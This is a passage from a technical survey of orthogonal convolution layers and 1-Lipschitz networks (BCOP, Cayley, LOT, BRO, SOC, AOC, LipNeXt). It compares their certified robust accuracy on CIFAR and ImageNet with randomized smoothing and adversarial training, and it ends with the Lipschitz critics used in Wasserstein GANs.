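| Cayley | No | Up to the whole image | Any with an eigenvalue of −1 |
| LOT | No | Up to the whole image | No gap among orthogonal $k \times k$ kernels |
| BRO | No | Up to the whole image | Any that isn't its own inverse |
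| SOC | Not in the original version | $n(k-1)+1$ with terms up to power $n$ | Any with determinant −1 |
| AOC | Yes | $k$ | Inherits BCOP's gaps |

### BCOP: composing small pieces

The Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP) of Li and colleagues builds filters from pieces that shift only part of each pixel. Let $P$ be a symmetric projector, a matrix with $P = P^\top = P^2$. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace, and $I - P$ keeps the perpendicular part. If $x_i$ is the list of channel values at pixel $i$, the 1×2 kernel $[P \;\; I-P]$ computes

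$$y_i = P x_i + (I - P)\,x_{i+1}.$$

One part of each pixel stays where it is, and the other moves one pixel to the left. Suppose there are two channels with values $a_i$ and $b_i$, and $P$ replaces both by their average. The outputs are then

$$\frac{a_i + b_i}{2} \pm \frac{a_{i+1} - b_{i+1}}{2}.$$

Each output channel mixes values from two pixels, which no orthogonal single-channel filter can do. The patches still overlap, but the overlap term is now $(I-P)P = P - P^2 = 0$.

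BCOP builds a $k \times k$ filter in four steps:

1. Orthogonalize a free matrix to get a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels within each pixel and can reduce their number.
2. Orthogonalize $2(k-1)$ further free matrices, each with half as many columns as rows. Each result $R$ gives a projector $P = RR^\top$.
3. Turn half of the projectors into 1×2 pieces and the other half into 2×1 pieces.
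4. Merge everything by block convolution, which computes the single filter equivalent to two convolutions in a row.

Merging filters of widths $a$ and $b$ gives a filter of width $a + b - 1$. A 3×3 filter needs four two-pixel filters and one 1×1 filter, so BCOP orthogonalizes five matrices regardless of image size. Once trained, the layer is an ordinary convolution.

Products of such pieces give every orthogonal convolution in one dimension, but not in two. Li and colleagues found an orthogonal 2×2 convolution that BCOP can't produce as a 2×2 filter. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, point out that BCOP can produce it as a 3×3 filter, but it is unknown whether this is true of every orthogonal 2×2 convolution. They describe finding a complete parameterization with a controlled filter size as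 an open problem.

Training is also harder because the set of orthogonal convolutions consists of separate pieces. The rank of a projector, which is the number of dimensions it keeps, is a whole number and can't change gradually, so gradient descent stays in the piece where it started. In one dimension, Li and colleagues count $2(k-1)c + 2$ pieces for $c$ channels. With one channel this gives $2k$, which matches the number of signed shifts, since there are $k$ positions and two signs. For 2×2 filters in two dimensions there are at least $2(c+1)^2$ pieces, or 8,450 with 64 channels.

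BCOP fixes every projector's rank at half the number of channels. Li and colleagues prove that doubling the number of channels compensates for this restriction, because a single connected component with $2c$ channels contains every convolution that the same construction can represent with $c$ channels and projectors of any rank. The doubled layer has four times as many parameters.

### One matrix per frequency

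A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. With circular padding, a single-channel convolution multiplies each wave by a complex number. For the filter $(0.6, 0.8)$, that number is $0.6 + 0.8e^{i\omega}$, where $\omega$ is the angle by which the wave advances from one position to the next. For a signal of length 4, $\omega$ takes the values 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The corresponding numbers have absolute values 1.4, 1, 0.2 and 1, which are the singular values found above.

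Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, use the version for several channels. Each number becomes a complex matrix that mixes the channels. In one dimension, if $K_j$ holds the weights at position $j$ of the filter, the matrix at frequency $\omega$ is

$$\tilde W(\omega) = \sum_j K_j e^{i\omega j}.$$

The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves lengths, so the singular values of the layer are those of all these small matrices. With equal numbers of input and output channels, the layer is orthogonal exactly when every small matrix is unitary, meaning that $\tilde W^*\tilde W = I$, where $*$ denotes the conjugate transpose. For the BCOP piece, the matrix is $P + e^{i\omega}(I-P)$, which leaves the $P$ part of each vector unchanged and multiplies the $I-P$ part by $e^{i\omega}$, a rotation in the complex plane.

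In the example with 64 channels and 32 by 32 images, there are 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64 instead of one with 65,536 rows. Orthogonalizing the small matrices takes about a million times less arithmetic.

However, a method that changes each frequency separately no longer controls the width of the filter. In the earlier example of $(0.6, 0.8)$ on four positions, scaling the number at each frequency to size 1 and transforming back gives the filter $(0.3, 0.9, -0.3, 0.1)$. This filter preserves every length but covers the whole signal. On longer signals this is unavoidable, because by the theorem about shifts, any short orthogonal filter with one channel is a signed shift.

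Sedghi, Gupta and Long ran into this problem in 2018 when they set the singular values of a convolution this way. They cut off the excess to recover a $k \times k$ filter, but this spoiled the orthogonality, so they alternated between setting the singular values and cutting the filter back to size. Trockman and Kolter found that about 50 rounds were needed.

### Cayley, LOT and BRO

Three constructions allow the filter to be wide and orthogonalize its matrix at each frequency with a map for dense matrices. They pad the filter with zeros to the size of the image, take the Fourier transform of both, multiply the image at each frequency by the corresponding orthogonalized matrix, and apply the inverse transform. The output is real because the matrices at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates, so the imaginary parts cancel.

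Trockman and Kolter's layer applies the Cayley transform to $\tilde A = \tilde W - \tilde W^*$ at each frequency. The required inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of $\tilde A$ are imaginary, so adding 1 can't make them zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the layers that should preserve length did so to within one part in 100,000, before and after training.

As with dense matrices, the Cayley transform can't produce an eigenvalue of −1. On an image of even width, this rules out a one-pixel shift, which has that eigenvalue because it reverses the sign of an alternating pattern. The transform does produce wide filters. On a signal of length 4, it turns the skew-symmetric filter that adds half of one neighbour and subtracts half of the other into $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which is the counterexample to the shift theorem moved by one place.

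LOT (Xu, Li and Li, 2022) computes the polar factor $(\tilde V\tilde V^*)^{-1/2}\tilde V$ at each frequency with Newton's iteration. It turns the filter $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(0.3, 0.9, -0.3, 0.1)$. If $V$ is already an orthogonal convolution, LOT returns it unchanged, so in principle it can represent every orthogonal convolution whose kernel fits the size of $V$. It also produces semi-orthogonal layers automatically when the numbers of input and output channels differ.

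The iteration is numerically sensitive because a filter that almost cancels some wave gives a nearly singular matrix at that frequency, which makes the inverse square root very large. Xu and colleagues start most layers from the identity and compute the final weights in 64-bit precision. Lai and colleagues found that starting from a common random initialization instead gave a layer that wasn't orthogonal, even in 64-bit precision.

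Lai and colleagues' BRO layer avoids iteration by building a block reflector at each frequency from a matrix $\tilde V$ with fewer columns than the layer has channels. If $\tilde V$ were square, the result would be $-I$ for every $V$, and the layer would learn nothing. A block reflector is its own inverse, but shifting an image by one pixel twice moves it by two pixels, so a single BRO layer can't represent a one-pixel shift. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that one layer can't represent every orthogonal convolution, and rely on experiments to show that deep networks of BRO layers are expressive enough.

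LOT and BRO pad the image with zeros before the transform and crop the result afterwards, so that opposite edges don't mix. Padding preserves the norm and cropping can't increase it, so the layer stays 1-Lipschitz, but cropping can discard a little of the signal.

After training, the orthogonal matrices in all three constructions can be stored, so the Fourier transforms are the only extra computation. But the stored matrices work for only one image size. For the example layer, they contain about 4.2 million complex numbers, compared with 36,864 real numbers in an ordinary filter.

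### SOC: an exponential made of convolutions

Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC), which Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, works directly on the pixels. From a free filter $V$ it forms $A = V - V^\top$, where transposing a filter means swapping its input and output channels and flipping it in space. The matrix of the convolution with $A$ is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal:

$$\exp(A)\,x = x + A \star x + \frac{A \star (A \star x)}{2!} + \cdots,$$

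where $\star$ denotes convolution. SOC applies the same small convolution repeatedly and adds the results, without ever forming the combined kernel. Each repetition widens the region that influences an output pixel. With 3×3 filters and terms up to the fifth power, the layer is equivalent to a single 11×11 convolution.

Boissin and colleagues show how to compute that kernel explicitly, using block convolution to merge the repeated filters once per update. The layer then doesn't need to store an intermediate image for every term during training. They expect little gain in speed, because convolution software is optimized for small filters.

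SOC keeps $V$ small to limit the error from truncating the series. Xu and colleagues object that this favours layers close to the identity, since $\exp(A)$ approaches $I$ as $V$ shrinks. In LOT, by contrast, rescaling $V$ does not change the layer.

### When an orthogonal convolution exists

For some combinations of channels, filter size and stride, no orthogonal convolution exists. The stride $S$ is the number of pixels by which the filter moves at each step. Achour and colleagues consider layers with $C$ input channels, $M$ output channels, $k \times k$ filters and circular padding, on images at least as large as the filter. They prove two conditions:

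- If $M \le CS^2$, so that the layer outputs no more numbers than it receives, an orthogonal version exists exactly when $M \le Ck^2$.
- If $M \ge CS^2$, an orthogonal version exists exactly when $S \le k$.

The limit $M \le Ck^2$ arises because the $M$ filters must be perpendicular to one another within a single patch, which has only $Ck^2$ numbers. A layer with $M \ge CS^2$ has to preserve every distance, so its stride can't be larger than the filter, because it would then skip pixels.

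Every layer with $S \le k$ meets the requirement, which covers most convolutions in use. The main exception is a shortcut in ResNet, a widely used image classifier. It has 1×1 filters, a stride of 2 and twice as many output channels as input channels. Since $2C \le 4C$, the first condition applies and requires $2C \le C$, which is impossible.

Other kinds of padding are much more restrictive, even at stride 1. If the network pads the image with zeros to keep its size, an orthogonal convolution must be equivalent to a 1×1 convolution, with nonzero weights only at the centre of each filter, because a filter that moved pixels would push some of them off the edge. Without padding, no convolution can preserve all distances, except perhaps on images only slightly larger than the filter.

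Approximate orthogonality may still be possible in these cases. In 2020, two groups extended the autocorrelation condition to several channels and added the squared deviations from it to the training loss. Achour and colleagues prove that, with circular padding and images at least $2k-1$ pixels wide, this penalty measures the orthogonality error of the full matrix. For a layer matrix $\mathcal{K}$ with no more rows than columns and an output of $N \times N$ pixels,

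$$\|\mathcal{K}\mathcal{K}^\top - I\|_F^2 = N^2 \times \text{penalty}.$$

They also bound the singular values independently of image size. For a layer with 128 input and output channels, 3×3 filters and a stride of 2, a penalty of one millionth keeps every singular value between about 0.98 and 1.02. Twenty such layers, each at the upper limit, could still stretch a distance by about 40%.

To test whether training can reach such small penalties, Achour and colleagues minimized the penalty alone for all 44,924 combinations in their test range that allow an orthogonal convolution. The result was nearly orthogonal whenever the layer's input and output sizes differed, but not for some layers whose input and output sizes were equal.

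### Strides and AOC

Image classifiers use strides to shrink the image as it passes through the network. The Cayley layer can't use them directly, because it has to invert a convolution, and a convolution that skips positions usually has no inverse. Like LOT and SOC, it emulates the stride by moving the pixels of each $s \times s$ block into separate channels and then applying an orthogonal convolution with stride 1.

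The rearranged image and the filter's input both have $s^2$ times as many channels. Boissin and colleagues calculate that emulation multiplies the computation needed to orthogonalize a matrix by $s^6$, because that computation grows with the cube of the matrix's size. The factor is 64 for a stride of 2 and 4,096 for a stride of 4. The increase can be smaller if the method's computation depends on the shorter side of the matrix. For example, Trockman and Kolter invert a matrix whose size is the smaller of the two channel counts.

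Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution (AOC), the construction that Boissin and colleagues propose, supports strides natively. It relies on a case in which orthogonalizing the reshaped kernel does work. If the stride equals the filter width, the patches don't overlap. With a stride of 2, the filter $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose rows are perpendicular and of length 1.

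For a filter whose width $k$ exceeds its stride $s$, AOC applies a BCOP convolution of width $k - s + 1$ and stride 1, then a reshaped kernel of width $s$ and stride $s$. Block convolution merges the two into one explicit filter of width $k$. For example, a 3×3 filter with stride 2 comes from two 2×2 filters.

Both parts of AOC must have orthonormal rows, or both must have orthonormal columns, because mixing the two can lose orthogonality. For example, widening a single number $x$ to $(x, 0)$ preserves its length, and the row $(0.6 \;\; 0.8)$ is semi-orthogonal, but together they return $0.6x$. With $c_i$ input and $c_o$ output channels, Boissin and colleagues guarantee that the parts match by setting the number of channels between them to the larger of $c_i$ and $c_o/s^2$ (rounded down). In a layer from 64 to 128 channels with a stride of 2, the BCOP part therefore works on 64 channels,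 whereas emulation would give it 256.

If a layer has at least as many input channels as output channels, AOC can skip the second part and apply the stride to the BCOP filter directly. The stride only deletes rows from the layer's matrix, and the remaining rows are still perpendicular and of length 1. This works even for a 1×1 filter with a stride of 2, so Boissin and colleagues overgeneralize when they say that no orthogonal kernel exists if the stride is larger than the filter.

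Because the construction produces an explicit filter, it also works for transposed convolutions, which enlarge an image, and for grouped convolutions, which split the channels into groups and filter each group separately. A grouped convolution is orthogonal exactly when the convolution within each group is orthogonal. However, BCOP needs at least two channels per group because its projectors have to keep one part of each pixel in place and move another.

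## Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

Between 2021 and 2026, the best certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 rose from 61.4% to 73.2% for 1-Lipschitz networks trained only on the dataset's own 50,000 images. The 61.4% came from Trockman and Kolter's Cayley layers. BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, reached 70.6% in 2025. The 73.2% came from LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in early 2026, and it still seems to be the record for 1-Lipschitz networks.

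The table adds CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes and slightly larger photographs). LiResNet is an earlier residual network from the same group as LipNeXt. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and the last three columns give CRA at 36/255.

| Network | Parameters (CIFAR) | Clean, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 29.2% | – |
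| LOT (2022) | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 35.2% | – |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 36.7% | 23.2% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 40.2% | 26.2% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 40.2% | 29.0% |
| LipNeXt, small (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 41.3% | 32.0% |
| LipNeXt, large (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 44.1% | 35.0% |

At a similar size, LipNeXt leads BRONet by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, and quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters adds another 2 points. The lead is larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the small version is 3 points ahead.

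The ranking also depends on the radius. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, AOL from 2022 still leads with 49.0% certified accuracy, followed by SLL with 47.1%, the small LipNeXt with 45.9% and the large LipNeXt with 43.3%. AOL's clean accuracy is only 71.6%, so its lead is partly due to the trade-off between accuracy and large margins, which the loss function controls.

### How LipNeXt works

Most of LipNeXt's parameters are in two square orthogonal matrices per block, $R$ and $M$. If $x$ holds a list of channel values for each pixel, a block computes

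$$x \;\mapsto\; \sigma\big(M R^\top S(R(x + p)) + b\big).$$

Here $p$ adds a trained number to each pixel position, $b$ adds a trained number to each channel, $S$ shifts some channels sideways, and $\sigma$ is the activation. The steps $p$, $b$, $R$, $S$, $R^\top$ and $M$ all leave distances unchanged, so only the activation can bring two inputs closer together.

The shift $S$ replaces convolution and has no trained weights. It moves one sixteenth of the channels up by one pixel, and the same share down, left and right. The remaining three quarters stay in place. Hu and colleagues base this design on their theorem about signed shifts. The matrix $R$ mixes the channels beforehand, so training can determine which combinations of channels move. Information can travel one pixel per block, or 32 pixels in 32 blocks.

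Pixels that leave one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge, which keeps the shift orthogonal but gives the network no information about where the edges are. The trained numbers in $p$ provide that information.

The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction $\beta$ of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is equivalent to MaxMin, apart from a rotation before and after. LipNeXt uses $\beta = 0.75$. After the last block, the network reduces each channel to one number, the Euclidean length of its values across all pixels. By the triangle inequality, this step cannot increase distances.

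### Keeping the matrices orthogonal

LipNeXt trains $R$ and $M$ by manifold optimization. At each step, the optimizer multiplies an orthogonal matrix by $\exp(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Hu and colleagues use a version of Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales each entry of the update according to the recent size of its gradients. Opposite entries of a skew-symmetric matrix have equal squares, so they receive the same rescaling and $\Delta$ stays skew-symmetric. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out the multiplication by $W^\top$ that makes the gradient skew-symmetric in the first place, though its update formula includes it.)

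Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would take too long. Large networks train with small learning rates, however, so $\Delta$ is usually small and a few terms of the series suffice:

| Frobenius norm of $\Delta$ | Approximation of $\exp(\Delta)$ |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | $I + \Delta + \Delta^2/2$ |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Adds $\Delta^3/6$ |
| 0.25 to 1 | Adds $\Delta^4/24$ |
| 1 or more | Full exponential |

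The SOC layer also truncates the exponential series, but it needs more terms because it exponentiates the weights themselves, which are much larger than a single update.

For a rotation by a small angle $\theta$, the shortest series stretches lengths by a factor of about $1 + \theta^4/8$. A Frobenius norm of 0.05 limits the angle to at most 0.035 radians, so one step stretches lengths by no more than two parts in ten million. The two longer series shrink lengths slightly. These errors can build up over many steps, so after each pass through the training data the optimizer replaces every matrix with its polar factor, the nearest orthogonal matrix. This requires a singular value decomposition, but only once per pass.

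A second stabilizer adapts Lookahead, which every few steps moves the weights halfway back to their earlier values. Averaging the old and new weights directly would break orthogonality. For example, the average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. Hu and colleagues instead add up the matrices $\Delta$ from the recent steps, halve the sum, and apply its exponential to the older weights. In the example, this gives a 45-degree rotation, which preserves length.

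### Which parts of LipNeXt matter

Hu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the 256-million-parameter network and retrained it on CIFAR-10:

| Change | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| No periodic return to the nearest orthogonal matrix | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| No Lookahead | 84.4% | 72.4% |
| No shifts | 62.2% | 53.6% |
| Shifts for all channels | 79.0% | 67.4% |
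| No position numbers $p$ | 84.3% | 72.1% |
| Zeros instead of wrapping at the edges | 84.6% | 72.6% |
| MaxMin instead of β-Abs | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| Absolute value of every channel | 84.3% | 72.5% |

The shifts matter most. Without them, $R$ and $R^\top$ cancel, the blocks exchange no information between pixels, and accuracy drops by almost 20 points. Shifting every channel also lowers accuracy. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about the features' original positions, but they didn't test this directly.

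Every other change lowers the score by about a point or less. With 10,000 test images, each score has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, and the table gives only one score per setting, so the ranking of the activations is uncertain. On CIFAR-100, however, all of these small differences are losses.

LipNeXt also trains reliably in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that modern AI chips process quickly. This reliability is one reason Hu and colleagues could train much larger networks than their predecessors. LiResNet's calculations occasionally overflowed in bfloat16 on ImageNet. BRONet uses Fourier transforms and therefore complex numbers, which current software handles poorly at low precision.

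### ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs, and for years its size was the main argument against 1-Lipschitz classifiers. Hu and colleagues compare the following networks at radius 36/255:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
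| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Without generated images, the largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points. Adding images from a diffusion model (an image generator) to BRONet's training set gains 3.1 points without adding parameters. This brings BRONet within half a point of the largest LipNeXt, which is more than 20 times its size, so more data can provide much of the gain that comes from size. The comparison includes no LipNeXt trained on generated ImageNet images, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

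Clean accuracy remains low. For comparison, an ordinary vision transformer with no robustness guarantee classifies 81% of ImageNet validation images correctly. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) used this transformer as a building block for other defences.

For radius 1, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks with a larger target margin. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% CRA, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. They report no BRONet score at this radius, so LipNeXt's 8-point CRA lead is over a much smaller and older network.

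Spread evenly over an image, a change of length 1 on ImageNet shifts each colour value about as much as a change of length 36/255 on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of length 1 could shift each of them by about two-thirds of one of its 255 steps. A change of length 36/255 would shift each by less than a tenth of a step. Measured by change per value, LipNeXt's 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 is therefore comparable to its 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1.

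Hu and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on 400 of the ImageNet classes and measured CRA at radius 1. With 32 blocks, CRA rose from 22.9% with 1,024 channels to 26.2% with 2,048 and 30.0% with 4,096. Each doubling of the width quadruples the number of parameters. Extra depth helped less. With 2,048 channels, CRA rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.9% with 64, then fell to 26.8% with 128. Among networks with a billion parameters, the one with 32 blocks had the highest CRA.

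### What limits accuracy

On the much smaller CIFAR datasets, increasing network size stops helping sooner. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further without adding data, clean accuracy kept rising but CRA fell. This is called robust overfitting, where the network learns wide margins around its training images that don't generalize to new ones. There is a possible early sign of it in the CIFAR-10 results, where going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised CRA by 2 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255.

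Training on generated images reduces the problem. It raises the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%. A version twice as large reaches 81.7%, with 92.7% clean accuracy, and 55.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-100. Brau and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. Altstidl and colleagues (2024) found that certified accuracy kept improving as they added generated images, and *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024), which introduced the improved LiResNet, reported gains of up to 8 points.

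More data also shrinks the differences between layers. Lai and colleagues trained networks with seven kinds of backbone on CIFAR-10 plus generated images. The networks' CRA at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO. The Cayley network reached 77.7%, 16 points more than Trockman and Kolter's original. The layer is built in essentially the same way, so most of the improvement must come from the rest of the network, the training method and the data.

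*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) explores why robustness needs so much data by constructing a problem that is easy to solve accurately but almost impossible to learn robustly. Each input has many large features, each randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and one tiny feature, $+\delta$ or $-\delta$. An arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to every combination of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches the label.

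A classifier that uses only the tiny feature is always right, but an attacker can erase that feature with a change of length $\delta$. A robust classifier has to learn the rule instead, and because the rule is arbitrary, the label of one combination gives no information about the others. With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and no learner can do better than guessing on the rest. Its robust accuracy is therefore below 51% on average over all possible rules, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for each one.

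Prach and Lampert find a milder version of the same effect in real images, which are not arbitrary in this way. In CIFAR-10, they identify directions along which the images hardly vary but which carry enough information for good accuracy. An ordinary network can use these directions, but a small attack would overwhelm them, so a robust network has to learn from the remaining ones.

Brau and colleagues also tested whether more data helps in practice, using 1-Lipschitz networks with AOL or CPL layers. Doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of CRA. If LipNeXt improved at that rate from its 73.2% CRA, reaching 90% would take about ten times as many images. The rate comes from smaller networks, though, and must fall as CRA approaches 100%.

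Lai and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have too little capacity, and prove that a family of functions with low capacity can't reach a low margin loss even on its training data. This seems to conflict with Prach and Lampert's finding that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly and still fail on new ones, which suggests that the limit is the data rather than capacity.

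The main limit on certified accuracy can differ between datasets. On CIFAR-10, capacity is no longer the main obstacle, since larger networks overfit unless they get more images. On ImageNet, which has over 20 times as many training images, LipNeXt still improves with size alone, which suggests that its predecessors were too small. BRONet's gain from generated images shows that data also limits accuracy on ImageNet.

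### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy than 1-Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. Lei and colleagues trained a vision transformer to recognize images through heavy noise and certified 51.2% of test images at radius 1, more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reached 64%.

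Hedayatnia and colleagues add noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model in a single step, and pass the result to a pretrained classifier. The diffusion model estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so the denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on. They therefore search for noise that produces especially misleading denoised images and train the classifier on those images. This raised CRA at radius 1 to 64%, compared with 59% when training used ordinary random noise.

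Both scores come from small samples of the test set. Lei and colleagues certified 500 images, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points, and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 100, which gives a margin of about 9 points. The gap with LipNeXt is much larger than either margin.

Smoothing also leads at small radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that standard smoothing certified 52.7% of ImageNet images at radius 0.25. LipNeXt certifies 41.2%, even at the smaller radius of 0.141. The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10, where Lei and colleagues certified 73.4% at radius 0.25 and the largest LipNeXt, trained with generated images, certifies 68.6% at 0.28.

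Smoothing probably leads in part because it can use large pretrained networks. Hedayatnia and colleagues combined a pretrained transformer with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model, and neither has to satisfy a Lipschitz constraint. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet alone and left training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

These two studies rely on sampling, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, and certification takes far longer than LipNeXt's single pass. Lei and colleagues' best result took 1 minute and 41 seconds per image on one GPU, with 100,000 noisy copies. A smaller version of their network took 6 seconds with 10,000 copies and reached 45.2% certified accuracy at radius 1. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes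 per image.

Attempts to avoid this sampling can weaken the guarantee. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method proposed in the comparison above, has a reported 46.5% at radius 1 in 10.8 seconds per image. It approximates the network with a linear function around the image, derives a simple probability distribution for the noisy predictions, and samples from it instead of running the network. The paper calls the resulting certificates formal guarantees, but the confidence bound applies to the approximation, and the radius does not account for the approximation error.

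In the paper's own results, the standard sampling method certified only 0.4% of ImageNet images at radius zero for a network trained without noise, because heavy noise ruins such a network's predictions. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which also starts from a network trained without noise, reported 67.0%. The approximation evidently misses most of the noise's effect on the network, so the 46.5% should not count as certified accuracy.

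### Adversarial training

Brau and colleagues, citing Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), report that the best adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10 reaches 74% accuracy under attack. This figure is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with LipNeXt's CRA of 73.2%, which is a lower bound.

The attackers probably differ in strength too. Brau and colleagues give no radius for the 74%, but the usual test for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Such a change can reach an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 12 times the radius in LipNeXt's test. If Bartoldson and colleagues used that test, their model withstands known attacks far larger than any LipNeXt can certify against.

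Adversarial training is also limited by data and computation. The 74% model was trained on 300 million generated images and used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

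## Generative models: GAN critics and invertible networks

A robustness certificate holds only if the Lipschitz bound behind it is correct. Generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling a training set, use Lipschitz constraints for other purposes. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the constraint keeps the training signal usable, and the bound can be quite wrong without doing harm. In an invertible residual network, the constraint guarantees that the network can run backwards, so the bound must be correct, as it must be for a robustness certificate.

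### Why GAN training stalls

A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes a real or generated image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

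and the generator to decrease it. The generator never receives a real image. Everything it learns comes through the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel of a generated image to make it look more real.

If real images have density $p$ and generated ones density $q$, the best discriminator is $p/(p+q)$. Realistic images occupy only a very small part of the space of all pixel values, so the two distributions may barely overlap. A discriminator can then return 1 around every real image and 0 around every generated one. It classifies every image correctly, but its gradient is zero around the generated images, so the generator cannot learn from it.

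In experiments from *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), a new discriminator trained against a frozen generator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generator had already trained for 25 epochs and produced good images.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, blame the way the loss compares distributions. With an ideal discriminator, the loss amounts to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of overlap. Suppose the real data lie on a vertical line segment and the generated data on a parallel copy at a horizontal distance $\theta$. The divergence is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ except zero, where it drops to 0, so it gives no hint that a smaller $\theta$ is better. (Their formula for the divergence lacks the factor of one half that this value requires.)

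The Wasserstein distance does shrink as the lines approach each other. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, the distance is the least work, in mass times distance moved, needed to turn one pile into the other. For the two lines it is $|\theta|$.

### The critic and the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

Searching over all ways of moving the earth is impractical for images. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality replaces it with a search over 1-Lipschitz functions:

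$$W(P, Q) = \max_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\le\,1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[f(x)].$$

In a Wasserstein GAN, a network called the critic serves as $f$. It replaces the discriminator and outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability.

Suppose the real data is a single point $a$ and the generated data is a single point $b$, at a distance $d$ from $a$. All the mass has to travel the distance between them, so $W = d$. A 1-Lipschitz critic satisfies $f(a) - f(b) \le d$. To reach $d$, it has to rise by $d$ along the line segment from $b$ to $a$, which has length $d$. Its slope can't exceed 1, so it must be exactly 1 along the whole segment. One such critic is $f(x) = u^\top x$, where $u$ is the unit vector pointing from $b$ to $a$.

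The generator therefore receives a gradient of length 1 that points toward the real data, whether the distance $d$ is 0.01 or 100. Without a Lipschitz limit, the critic could increase the gap without bound by multiplying its scores. With a limit of $K$ instead of 1, the maximum gap is $Kd$, and the direction of the gradient stays the same. A critic whose slope can only reach 0.8 gives a distance estimate of $0.8d$.

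Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) prove in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that, under mild conditions, the optimal critic has slope 1 along the straight line between each generated point and the real point that the optimal transport plan pairs with it.

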